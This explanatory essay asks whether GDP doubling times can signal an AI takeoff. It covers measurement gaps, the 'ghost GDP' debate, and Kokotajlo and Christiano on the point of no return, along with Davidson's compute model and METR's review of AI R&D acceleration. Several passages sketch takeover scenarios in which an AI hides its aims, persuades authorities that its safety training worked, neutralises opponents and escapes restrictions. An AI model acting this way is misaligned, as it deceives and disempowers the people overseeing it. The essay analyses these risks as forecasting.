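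For housework, measured output depends heavily on who owns the robot. European Union rules, for example, count a paid cleaner's work but not the cleaning a household does for itself. Harford (2025), in *Elon Musk is wrong about GDP*, recalls the old line that GDP falls when a man marries his housekeeper. Buying a robot has a similar effect. If a family pays a cleaner $10,000 a year, GDP includes $10,000 of cleaning. If the family buys a $12,000 robot that lasts six years, GDP includes an average of $2,000 a year for the robot and nothing for the cleaning. If it hires the same robot from a company for $5,000 a year, GDP includes $5,000. The house is equally clean in all three cases, though the family can spend what it saves on other things.

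According to CISSTAT's *Production Boundary of the SNA*, the international System of National Accounts (SNA) counts knowledge products, such as software, as production when an organisation makes them for its own use, but not when households make them for themselves. A program that AI writes for a company's staff can therefore count as investment, while the same program written for a family adds only the price of the AI subscription to measured output.

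Home use of AI is already common. Stanford (2026) reports that generative AI makes people 76% to 176% more efficient at digital chores such as job hunting and planning trips. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults how much money they would accept to give up AI chatbots for a month. The average answer rose from $98 in July 2025 to $124.50 in March 2026. The paper estimates that the annual benefit to users rose from $116 billion to $172 billion, based on these answers and the number of users.

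The increase is less than 0.2% of US GDP, so leaving it out hardly affects the economy's measured doubling time today. It is also very unevenly spread, since the median person wanted only $11.40 a month. For every product, GDP leaves out what buyers gain beyond the price they pay, so adding this gain for AI alone would exaggerate AI's share of the economy.

National borders also affect measured output. *Burning the Bridge* (2026) models a country whose companies replace local workers with AI agents from foreign suppliers, and so import part of what they used to produce. With figures based on Brazil, the model shows that greater use of foreign agents in local services can lower the country's value added if the suppliers' bargaining share exceeds about 0.15, however cheap the agents are to run. The suppliers' own countries record the income, so world output does not fall by the same amount.

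Korinek and McKelvey propose a separate account for AI. They imagine that all AI activity takes place on an island that trades with the human economy. In 2025 the American part of this island produced about $110 billion of computing for research and training, and $164 billion of AI services. Subtracting the $23 billion of electricity and human labour it bought leaves an "AI GDP" of about $251 billion. Because the estimate starts from computing power instead of sales, it includes AI services that companies give away.

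In current dollars, this AI GDP has been doubling about every nine months. With Korinek and McKelvey's quality adjustment, it doubles every two and a half months. The measure is useful for tracking the industry, but it can't replace GDP in Christiano's test. Conversable Economist's *Is GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) argues that a twentyfold increase in quality-adjusted AI doesn't mean AI has become twenty times as valuable to its users.

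### Growth that people do not consume

In a hypothetical economy that produces $100 billion a year, workers earn $60 billion and spend all of it. The owners of capital earn $40 billion, spend half on themselves and invest the other half. Four years later, machines do most of the work and output has doubled to $200 billion, but household consumption is still $80 billion. Workers still earn and spend $60 billion, and owners still spend $20 billion on themselves and invest the remaining $120 billion in factories, robots and chips.

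Binder's one-year doubling time assumes an even more extreme version, in which the economy reinvests all its output. But the machines can make consumer goods later. If owners in the imaginary economy kept investing 60% of output, consumption would double when output next doubled. The move towards investment would delay people's gains by one doubling, or four years at the same pace. Consumption could stay flat for longer if competition between countries or companies kept raising the share of output invested. Columbia Business School's *660 Billion Disconnect Between Corporate Accounting and GDP* makes a similar distinction between growth from household consumption and growth from a race to spend on capital.

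The economist Robert Barro argues that adding consumption and investment counts some production twice. An Econlib post illustrates this with a $1 billion battery factory that lasts 20 years and sells $3.3 billion of batteries. Over its life, the factory adds $4.3 billion to GDP, although consumers receive only $3.3 billion of goods. A reply quoted in the same post is that GDP is sometimes misinterpreted rather than mismeasured. This seems right, because GDP measures production, which includes building the factory.

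For Christiano's purpose, measured output should probably include investment, because he chose output as an indicator of AI's wider effects, including military ones. An economy that builds six times as many machines has changed a great deal, even if nobody lives better yet. Consumption measures living standards better, but it could miss a takeoff that was already well under way.

Research is the hardest kind of investment to value, and Christiano thought the result of his test could depend on how it was valued. He wrote that the most generous reading of his prediction would have alien accountants look at Earth and value each investment at the present value of everything it would eventually bring. By that standard, he considered a fast takeoff fairly unlikely.

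Suppose AI research in a $100 billion economy costs $2 billion and produces methods that will bring in future income worth $100 billion today. Official statisticians would usually value research done inside a company at its cost, $2 billion. The alien accountants would record $100 billion, so output would roughly double before any factory used the new methods. If such discoveries came gradually, the aliens' method would bring growth forward and make a four-year doubling more likely to come before a one-year doubling. If a single year's research accounted for most of the value, their method would produce a one-year doubling. Using their method today would require first predicting how AI will change the economy.

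### Chips that wear out quickly

GDP includes machines that only replace worn-out ones. Net domestic product subtracts this wear and tear, along with the value machines lose when better models make them obsolete.

Suppose the imaginary economy starts with $300 billion of capital that loses 5% of its value each year. Depreciation is $15 billion, so net product is $85 billion. Four years later the economy still has that capital and has added about $120 billion of chips and robots. If these new machines lose a quarter of their value each year, total depreciation is $45 billion and net product is $155 billion. At that pace, net product doubles in 4.6 years. If they lose half their value each year, the same investment leaves only about $100 billion of new machines, net product is $135 billion, and doubling takes six years.

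Gross and net output grow at different rates because the kind of capital changes. If capital depreciates at a rate δ and each dollar of yearly output requires v dollars of capital, net product is a fraction 1 − δ × v of GDP, ignoring the depletion of natural resources. Once δ and v are constant, gross and net output double at the same pace. Short-lived chips therefore distort measured growth mainly during the transition, which is the period that Christiano's test covers.

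Carpinelli and colleagues expect data centres to add much less to net income than to gross income over long periods, because owners must keep replacing the equipment. At recent prices, though, rent more than covers replacement. A rack of 72 AI chips costs about $4.5 million to install and $0.2 million a year to run, and rents for at least $6.6 million a year. Even if the owner had to replace the whole installation every three years, at $1.5 million a year, at least $4.9 million a year would remain. If competition cut the rent to $2 million a year, the rack would still add $1.8 million a year to gross output, but only $0.3 million would remain after replacement.

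The international rules are moving towards net measures. ISWGNA (2024), the working group that oversees the SNA, recommended treating growth in net domestic product as the conceptually preferred measure of economic growth, alongside growth in GDP. The new measure also subtracts the depletion of natural resources. Changemakr Asia reports that governments agreed to try to introduce it by 2029 or 2030.

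Net figures depend on estimates of how long assets last, and IMF and ISWGNA's *Promoting the production and application of Net instead of Gross product* (2023) calls for more reliable estimates. The lifespan of AI chips is especially hard to estimate because better chips can make them obsolete within a few years and heat can damage them, but owners can also move old chips to less demanding work.

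### Whose demand sets the prices

Real GDP weights each good by its price, which depends on how much money buyers have as well as on what they want. Suppose an automated workshop can make either 100 wheelchairs or one yacht in a month. Unemployed people can pay $100 for each wheelchair, while a rich machine owner will pay $100,000 for the yacht. The yacht would add ten times as much to GDP as all the wheelchairs. As more income goes to machine owners, their wishes increasingly determine both what machines make and how much each good counts in GDP.

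In the extreme scenario that Korinek and colleagues describe, the labour share falls from 60% to 45% by 2030, and output is 32% higher than it would be without AI. If the labour share would otherwise have stayed at 60%, total wages are about 1% lower than without AI, while capital income is more than 80% higher. Wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, and wages in other occupations are 34% higher.

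Growiec and colleagues expect the share of income going to physical capital, including computers and robots, to rise towards 100% once AI can do every essential task. Ownership of capital is much more concentrated than the ability to work. The Gini coefficient measures inequality from 0, for complete equality, to 1, if one person has everything. They cite American values of 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. They think the most effective remedies would be to give everyone a share of capital or pay a basic income from taxes on it. Either would also spread purchasing power, so that prices reflected more people's wishes.

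Their model allows for AI systems that keep income themselves. They note that this has the same effect on a country's inhabitants as foreign ownership, because the gains go to someone else. In the imaginary economy, capital earns $140 billion after four years. If AI-run companies with no human owner kept $100 billion of that, people would receive $100 billion in total, the same as at the start, even though GDP had doubled.

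Purchases by AI-run companies would raise a further problem, because statisticians treat whatever a company buys as an input or an investment, never as consumption. If such a company spent $4 million on electricity for calculations that served only the AI's own goals, the electricity would count as an input and add nothing to GDP. If a human shareholder took the same $4 million as a dividend and bought electricity for the same calculations, it would count as consumption.

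The definition of output affects Yudkowsky's prediction that the first one-year doubling would come without a four-year doubling before it, because he made it on the condition that the AI's own activities counted as output. Under current rules, statisticians would count the factories and computers an AI built, but not everything it did with them.

### The "ghost GDP" debate

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* made these worries briefly famous in February 2026. It is written as a memo from June 2028, when US unemployment has reached 10.2% and share prices are 38% below their peak. In the scenario, AI has replaced many office workers, who then spend less, while the machines spend nothing on discretionary goods. Companies respond to weaker sales by buying more AI and cutting more jobs. Productivity and GDP looked excellent at first, but commentators in the story call the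 growth "ghost GDP" because it "never circulates through the real economy".

James Van Geelen, who founded Citrini Research, wrote the essay with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah, according to Brady (2026). They present it as a scenario rather than a prediction, but investors reacted to it. Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend* (2026) notes that IBM's shares fell about 13% the next day. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggests that this may have been the first market dip partly caused by a self-published work of fiction.

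The trading firm Citadel Securities replied that the real crisis was ignorance of basic macroeconomics, according to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). *The Core Debate* (2026), a blog post by pakerepoints about the dispute, traces the critics' case to Say's law, the idea that supply creates its own demand.

Taken literally, ghost GDP can't exist. GDP is the sum of consumption, investment, government spending and exports, minus imports (Conversable Economist, *Mistaken Identities*, 2025), so somebody has to buy the output. Unsold goods count as investment in inventories, but companies soon stop making goods they can't sell. Production also generates income equal to the value of the output. In the imaginary economy, all $200 billion circulates, but most of it goes from owners to the companies that build their machines.

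The essay puts consumer spending at 70% of GDP. If it fell by 5% in a year while GDP grew by 6%, all other spending would have to grow by about 32%. A boom in AI investment might produce that growth for a while, and in the essay companies do invest their record profits in AI computing. Without such a boom, the fall in consumer spending would show up as slower GDP growth.

But the accounting doesn't show that workers would find new jobs or that demand would hold up. Say's law is that stronger claim, and recessions are evidence against it, at least in the short run. The Anthropic Institute's model can't settle the question, because Korinek and colleagues leave out how job losses reduce demand and so cause further job losses. If Citrini's spiral occurred, it would make a four-year doubling less likely. If owners invested enough to prevent it, output could double quickly while workers gained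 very little.

### When wages no longer provide a yardstick

Economic historians often compare distant periods by how long someone had to work to buy a loaf of bread or an hour of light. This works reasonably well when most people live by selling their labour, but it would work badly if wages and output diverged.

At a wage of $20 an hour, output of $100 billion is worth 5 billion hours of work. Suppose real output doubles to $200 billion over four years. If the real wage doubles too, output is still worth 5 billion hours and appears not to have grown. If the wage halves instead, output is worth 20 billion hours and appears to have doubled every two years.

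Korinek and McKelvey think wages could become more important in pricing AI for a time. Buyers now tend to compare an AI system with earlier ones, but they may compare it with a worker's wage once it can replace the worker. AI prices might then fall more slowly or even rise, and growth in AI capacity would appear more directly in GDP. A billion hours of AI legal work would be worth $50 billion at a lawyer's wage of $50 an hour, but only $1 billion if AI cost $1 an hour. While AI is scarce, its price could stay near the wage. Once it is plentiful, competition would pull the wage down towards the cost of AI, so the wage could no longer be an independent standard for valuing AI work.

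Wages also help determine the recorded value of services that nobody sells. Statisticians often value state schooling by what it costs. If a school with ten teachers, each paid $60,000, replaces five of them with AI that costs $10,000 in total, its costs fall from $600,000 to $310,000. The recorded value of its teaching in current dollars nearly halves, even if the pupils learn just as much. Counting pupils and testing what they have learned would give a better measure of real output, but the output of most other public services is harder to measure.

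Some writers conclude that economics needs a different theory of value. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that AI able to do most thinking would separate production from labour and prices from social value. Ruan adds that satisfying people's wants could become poor evidence of their well-being, because an AI system can encourage the wants it then satisfies. Ruan proposes valuing an activity by how much it adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened without it. The valuation also depends on who benefits, and gains in one area cannot make up for losses that cross a critical threshold in another. Ruan keeps GDP as a partial signal.

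In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) also call for new economic theories to prepare for human-level AI. They want economies to aim for human well-being, social equity and environmental sustainability instead of GDP growth. They would replace maximising with "satisficing", which means trying to reach an adequate level and then stopping.

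Neither proposal gives an alternative doubling time. Ruan deliberately offers no formula, and a society doesn't try to keep doubling an adequate level of health or security. The proposals mainly concern what an economy should achieve. A government that adopted either would still need to know whether its neighbour's industrial output was doubling every two years.

### Figures to publish beside GDP

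The strongest defence of the national accounts is that they already cover economies where capital earns much of the income. Guyana's output grew more than sixfold after it began pumping oil, but some of the profits belong to foreign companies, and gross national income excludes those profits. Income kept by AI systems likewise does not reach people, so statisticians could subtract it too and publish the income that people receive.

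Many other useful figures already exist. The accounts include household disposable income, consumption, saving and net worth, as the United Nations points out in its draft of the new SNA. Household income and consumption correspond closely to measures of households' economic welfare, as IPSP (2026), the International Panel on Social Progress, notes. For the imaginary economy, a few such figures already reveal most of what GDP hides:

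| Measure | At the start | Four years later | Time to double at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | $100 billion | $200 billion | 4 years |
| Net product, if new machines lose a quarter of their value each year | $85 billion | $155 billion | 4.6 years |
| Household consumption | $80 billion | $80 billion | No growth |
| Wages | $60 billion | $60 billion | No growth |
| Labour share | 60% | 30% | – |

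Net product subtracts depreciation, so it can account for short-lived chips if statisticians can estimate how long the chips last. Consumption per person shows whether people are receiving more goods, and the labour share shows how much income goes to workers. Neither shows how consumption is distributed, so statisticians also need a measure of inequality between households. Separate accounts for household production can include the work of robots and AI at home, but statisticians would have to put a price on work that nobody sells, and wages would become a less reliable guide to that price.

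The remaining problems are harder to solve by reporting an additional figure. An average of everyone's consumption still uses prices that mostly reflect rich people's demand. Statisticians cannot measure the future value of AI research before anyone knows what it will lead to. And if AI systems held assets, statisticians would have to decide whether to count what those systems bought for themselves as consumption.

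## Whether output would accelerate before the decisive events

Better statistics would help people respond to AI only if output accelerated while they could still change the outcome. Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that it would. In his essay against using GDP to measure takeoff, the date that matters is the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That could be the day a hostile AI system seizes control, but he thinks it would probably come earlier, perhaps when a developer finishes training the system or deploys it. It could even come years before that, if weaker AI had already done enough damage. He expects people to lose influence gradually.

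### Two effects with separate delays

Kokotajlo assumes that only AI is likely to speed up world growth in the next two decades or so. He doubts that fusion power, space mining or 3D printing could do it in that time. Faster growth would therefore result from AI's abilities, after a delay while companies develop products, build factories and win customers. The point of no return would also result from AI's abilities after a delay. But the two effects may depend on different abilities and have different delays, so we have no particular reason to expect them at the same time.

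Suppose AI that can speed up growth arrives in year G and takes d₁ years to do so, while AI that can cause a point of no return arrives in year P and takes d₂ years. Output accelerates first only if

G + d₁ < P + d₂, which means P − G > d₁ − d₂.

Growth will rise before the point of no return only if the economically useful AI arrives earlier than the dangerous AI by more than the difference between their delays in taking effect. If the useful AI arrives in 2030 and takes five years to raise growth, while the dangerous AI arrives in 2033 and takes one year to bring about the point of no return, that point comes in 2034, a year before growth rises. Statisticians would then need several more quarters to tell the acceleration from noise.

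Kokotajlo suggests many ways the decisive events could come before output accelerates. To raise world growth to 9% or more, AI probably has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces, but a single system that costs $1 million a day could still be the power behind a political faction. Wars can also be faster than industrial change. Cortés conquered Mexico in only two years. Instead of conquering anything, an AI system might only have to persuade the authorities that its safety training had worked, which many respected people would already be saying.

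In other scenarios no AI system tries to take over. Rival governments might keep their best AI to themselves, so it adds little to growth. Persuasive AI might damage public debate until societies can no longer deal with the problem. AI might also improve research tools so quickly that one generation becomes dangerous before an earlier one has spread through the economy.

These scenarios show that the point of no return and the acceleration of growth could happen at different times, but they don't show which is more likely to come first. Kokotajlo thinks the point of no return will probably come first, and that most of the risk from AI is in cases where it does. He also accepts that it could come years after growth accelerates.

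### Cases where the doubling test misleads

Kokotajlo would define a slow takeoff by conditions before the point of no return rather than by output. By his definition, takeoff is slower if there are small failures to learn from, if AI systems differ from one another, if many people are worried, if several projects have similar abilities, and if the world is already changing fast. He describes two scenarios in which this definition and the doubling test produce different results.

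In one scenario, companies spend several years selling profitable AI, many developers compete, and small failures alarm everyone. But new products take years to spread, while an AI system that hides its aims needs much less time to neutralise its opponents, so the point of no return passes before growth accelerates. Research then speeds up, and growth jumps from 3% to 300% a year without a period near 30%. This takeoff fails the doubling test, although people had plenty of warning.

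In the second scenario, a government and a leading technology company take over all the major computing centres and build a human-level system. It costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or $20 million for a 2,000-hour working year, so hardly any business would use it for an ordinary job. But it predicts human behaviour well enough to neutralise its opponents, and the point of no return soon passes. Output accelerates only as the system becomes cheaper and escapes the restrictions on it, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff passes the test, but the four-year doubling comes too late to serve as a warning.

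Requiring the four-year doubling to finish before the point of no return would fix the second case. But output figures can't show when that point is, so the test would lose the precision that made it attractive.

### European conquest and world output

Kokotajlo's historical example is the European empires. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans, but world output still seemed to be on its old trend. The industrial revolution is usually dated from around 1760, and world growth did not really pick up until about 1850. Kokotajlo thinks people outside Europe had passed something like a point of no return by 1700, because they could do little to stop Western dominance.

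Christiano replied that growth was already extraordinary by then, especially in Europe. Population is a rough guide to output in this period, and he compared its growth in Britain and Spain with growth in the world as a whole:

| Annual population growth | 1000–1500 | 1500–1700 | 1700–1820 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 0.14% | 0.39% | 0.76% |
| Spain | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.28% |
| World | 0.09% | 0.18% | 0.41% |

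Even 0.14% a year was fast by earlier standards. If the world economy had kept up that pace from 5000 BC to 1000 AD, it would have grown about 4,000-fold, whereas rough estimates suggest it grew about 50-fold.

Kokotajlo answered that growth had sometimes been faster than that in single centuries before 1500, so an observer could not have been confident of a lasting change until about 1700. Christiano replied that, at modern speeds, this would be like US output doubling in 15 years and then in seven, with observers recognising a new era only at the end of the second doubling. He said that would not surprise him, and he was not sure that he and Kokotajlo really disagreed. Kokotajlo concluded that the precedent supported his view less than he had thought, and agreed that output in the leading countries would be a better guide than world output.

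Still, the figures for Spain support Kokotajlo's view. Spain made many of the early conquests, yet its population grew hardly any faster between 1500 and 1700 than it had before. Christiano's modern version also fits poorly with his own criterion. Everyone would notice a seven-year doubling, which means growth of about 10% a year, but it would not meet the criterion of a four-year doubling. Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on a single analogy.

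### Whether AI products would spread in time

Christiano still expects growth to accelerate before the point of no return. By Kokotajlo's account of their conversation, Christiano's main reason is that companies will develop AI products much faster than earlier products. They could then deploy a system throughout the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one exists, which would make d₁ small in the inequality above. That is plausible for software, which can reach users in a day, but less so for robots and factories.

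In a 2023 draft report on takeoff speeds, Davidson made a related estimate. He gave only a 15% chance that AI would be adding less than $3 trillion a year to the world economy by the time some AI could disempower humanity. Automating about 6% of cognitive work would add that much, and he expected AI to be able to do more than 60% of such work, and probably more than 85%, before it became that dangerous. Another reason to expect large economic effects first is that developers are trying to make AI useful, while many people are trying to stop it from taking over.

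But $3 trillion is only about 2.5% of current world output. If AI's contribution took five years to reach that level, it would add half a percentage point to annual growth and shorten the doubling time from about 23 years to 20. Ordinary year-to-year variation could hide a change of that size. So even if Davidson is right about AI's value, Kokotajlo could still be right that output gives no clear warning.

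Earlier technologies suggest that d₁ could be long, and that growth might even fall at first. Many industries can use general-purpose technologies such as steam engines, electric motors and computers, but only after costly reorganisation. The economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, summarising research on these technologies, write that the first effect may be to reduce output, productivity and employment.

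Suppose companies in an economy growing at 3% a year move an extra 1% of their staff each year from normal work to redesigning jobs around AI. If output falls in proportion, measured growth drops to about 2% for as long as this continues. Statisticians would count the AI software as investment, but usually not the time staff spend reorganising. Someone watching only total output might conclude that AI was useless. When the staff return to normal work with better methods, growth would rise above 3% for a while.

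This history supports Kokotajlo's argument only if the point of no return doesn't need similar reorganisation. AI research probably needs less reorganisation than most work, since developers can use their own systems without waiting for customers. Davidson also expects regulation to restrict this use of AI less than others. He thinks AI might go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them in about three years. But if AI did what its developers intended, he would expect its use to take about ten years to spread from 20% of tasks to more than 95%.

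### From a fifth of tasks to all of them

Davidson prefers to measure takeoff by the time between AI that could readily do 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value, and AI that could readily do 100%. "Readily" means companies could profitably automate the task after less than a year of engineering and reorganisation. The measure concerns what AI could do, so slow adoption doesn't hide progress.

To estimate the length of this period, Davidson uses "effective compute", the computing power used to train a system multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. The estimate is a simple division:

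years = difficulty gap / yearly growth in effective compute.

Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give a median gap of about 3.5 factors of ten and growth of 1.3 factors of ten a year, so the transition takes about three years. It takes six months if the gap is one factor of ten and growth is two a year, and 16 years if the gap is eight and growth is half a factor of ten a year.

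The slides also give median doubling times from the full model, in years:

| Time before AI can do all tasks | World output | Quality of AI software | Computing power per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 21.1 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 5 years | 8.4 | 2.4 | 2.7 |
| 2 years | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 1 year | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Output gives several years of warning here, because it is already growing by almost 9% a year five years before full automation. But the model assumes that people use AI as soon as it exists. If every effect on output came five years later, output would still be doubling only about every eight years on the day AI became able to do everything. (This is a crude adjustment, since slower growth would also reduce investment in AI.)

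Even without a delay, this takeoff looks fast by Christiano's standard, which calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. If we treat the medians as growth rates along a single path and interpolate between them, output grows by a factor of about 1.7 to 1.9 in the four years before its first one-year doubling. That is just short of the required doubling, although nothing in the model improves abruptly.

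The main weakness of Davidson's measure is that nobody can observe it directly. Someone has to judge which tasks AI could profitably take over within a year, including tasks that no company has tried to automate. Starting at 20% is also arbitrary, as the slides acknowledge. If a system became dangerous because it was exceptionally good at persuasion or hacking, the point of no return could come while AI was still poor at many ordinary jobs.

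### Computing power, energy and robots

Physical quantities are easier to count than economic output, and they don't depend on prices or on what statisticians include in GDP. Training compute for the leading AI models doubled every five to six months between 2010 and 2024, according to O'Neill and colleagues, and the difficulty of the tasks that models can complete has been doubling about every seven months. Moore's law implied that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.

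Computing power can rise well before output does, because developers buy chips before they have a product to sell. But chip counts leave out improvements in algorithms. In Davidson's slides, the computing power used in the largest training runs had been growing about 4-fold a year, and better algorithms added another 2.5-fold. During takeoff, he expects computing power to grow 3.2-fold a year and algorithms to contribute 6.3-fold. Computing power alone would then show growth slowing, while growth in effective compute, which combines the two, rose from 10-fold to 20-fold a year.

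Energy use, numbers of robots and industrial capacity would probably rise later, with much of the same delay as output, because people or machines have to build power stations and factories first. These measures would be most useful for detecting an industrial expansion like the one Binder models, in which automated factories mainly build more factories. A count of robots would also help show whether AI could act in the physical world without human help. None of these figures would reveal an AI system that gained power by persuading people.

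### The speed of AI research

If AI speeds up its own development, research should accelerate first. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for this acceleration inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewed about 15 employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power and AI use.

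METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. The main evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with a lot of uncertainty.

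Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that most of the public evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to more complicated work. Outsiders also can't check all of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the released models alone are consistent with a single jump and no lasting change of pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

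OpenAI measures how often its coding agents complete individual tasks without help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), they completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Emberson calculates in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers would pay, has recently been doubling about once a month.

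None of these figures measures the speed of research. By Amdahl's law, even instant coding would at most double the pace of researchers who spend half their time writing code. Kwa, a researcher at METR, makes a similar point about inferring faster research from the amount of code Anthropic's staff produce. Extra code may also come from testing more ideas that turn out to be poor. The capabilities index avoids this problem because it measures the resulting models, but its units are arbitrary, so improving twice as fast on the index needn't make AI twice as useful.

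METR's estimate allows a rough comparison with Davidson's framework. If AI accounts for 80% of a doubling in pace, AI has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. Davidson guessed that when AI could readily do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, it would have sped up AI research by at least 1.3 times and quite possibly 1.8. On those guesses, his three-year transition may already have begun at Anthropic. But AI research may be much easier to automate than most work, in which case AI might still be well short of 20% elsewhere.

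None of this was visible in aggregate growth in the same months. US output grew by only about 2.2% over the year to the third quarter. Kokotajlo would expect that, but so would Christiano, who never claimed that output would respond to the first signs of faster research. If research sped up tenfold and growth stayed near 3%, that would be stronger evidence for Kokotajlo's view.

Measures of research speed can also prompt decisions while output is still growing normally. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

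This kind of assessment depends on the developer's cooperation, and a secret government project like the one in Kokotajlo's second scenario would have little reason to invite inspectors. Outsiders could still look for its data centres and measure their electricity use. But such measurements would probably not have revealed the change at Anthropic, since METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.
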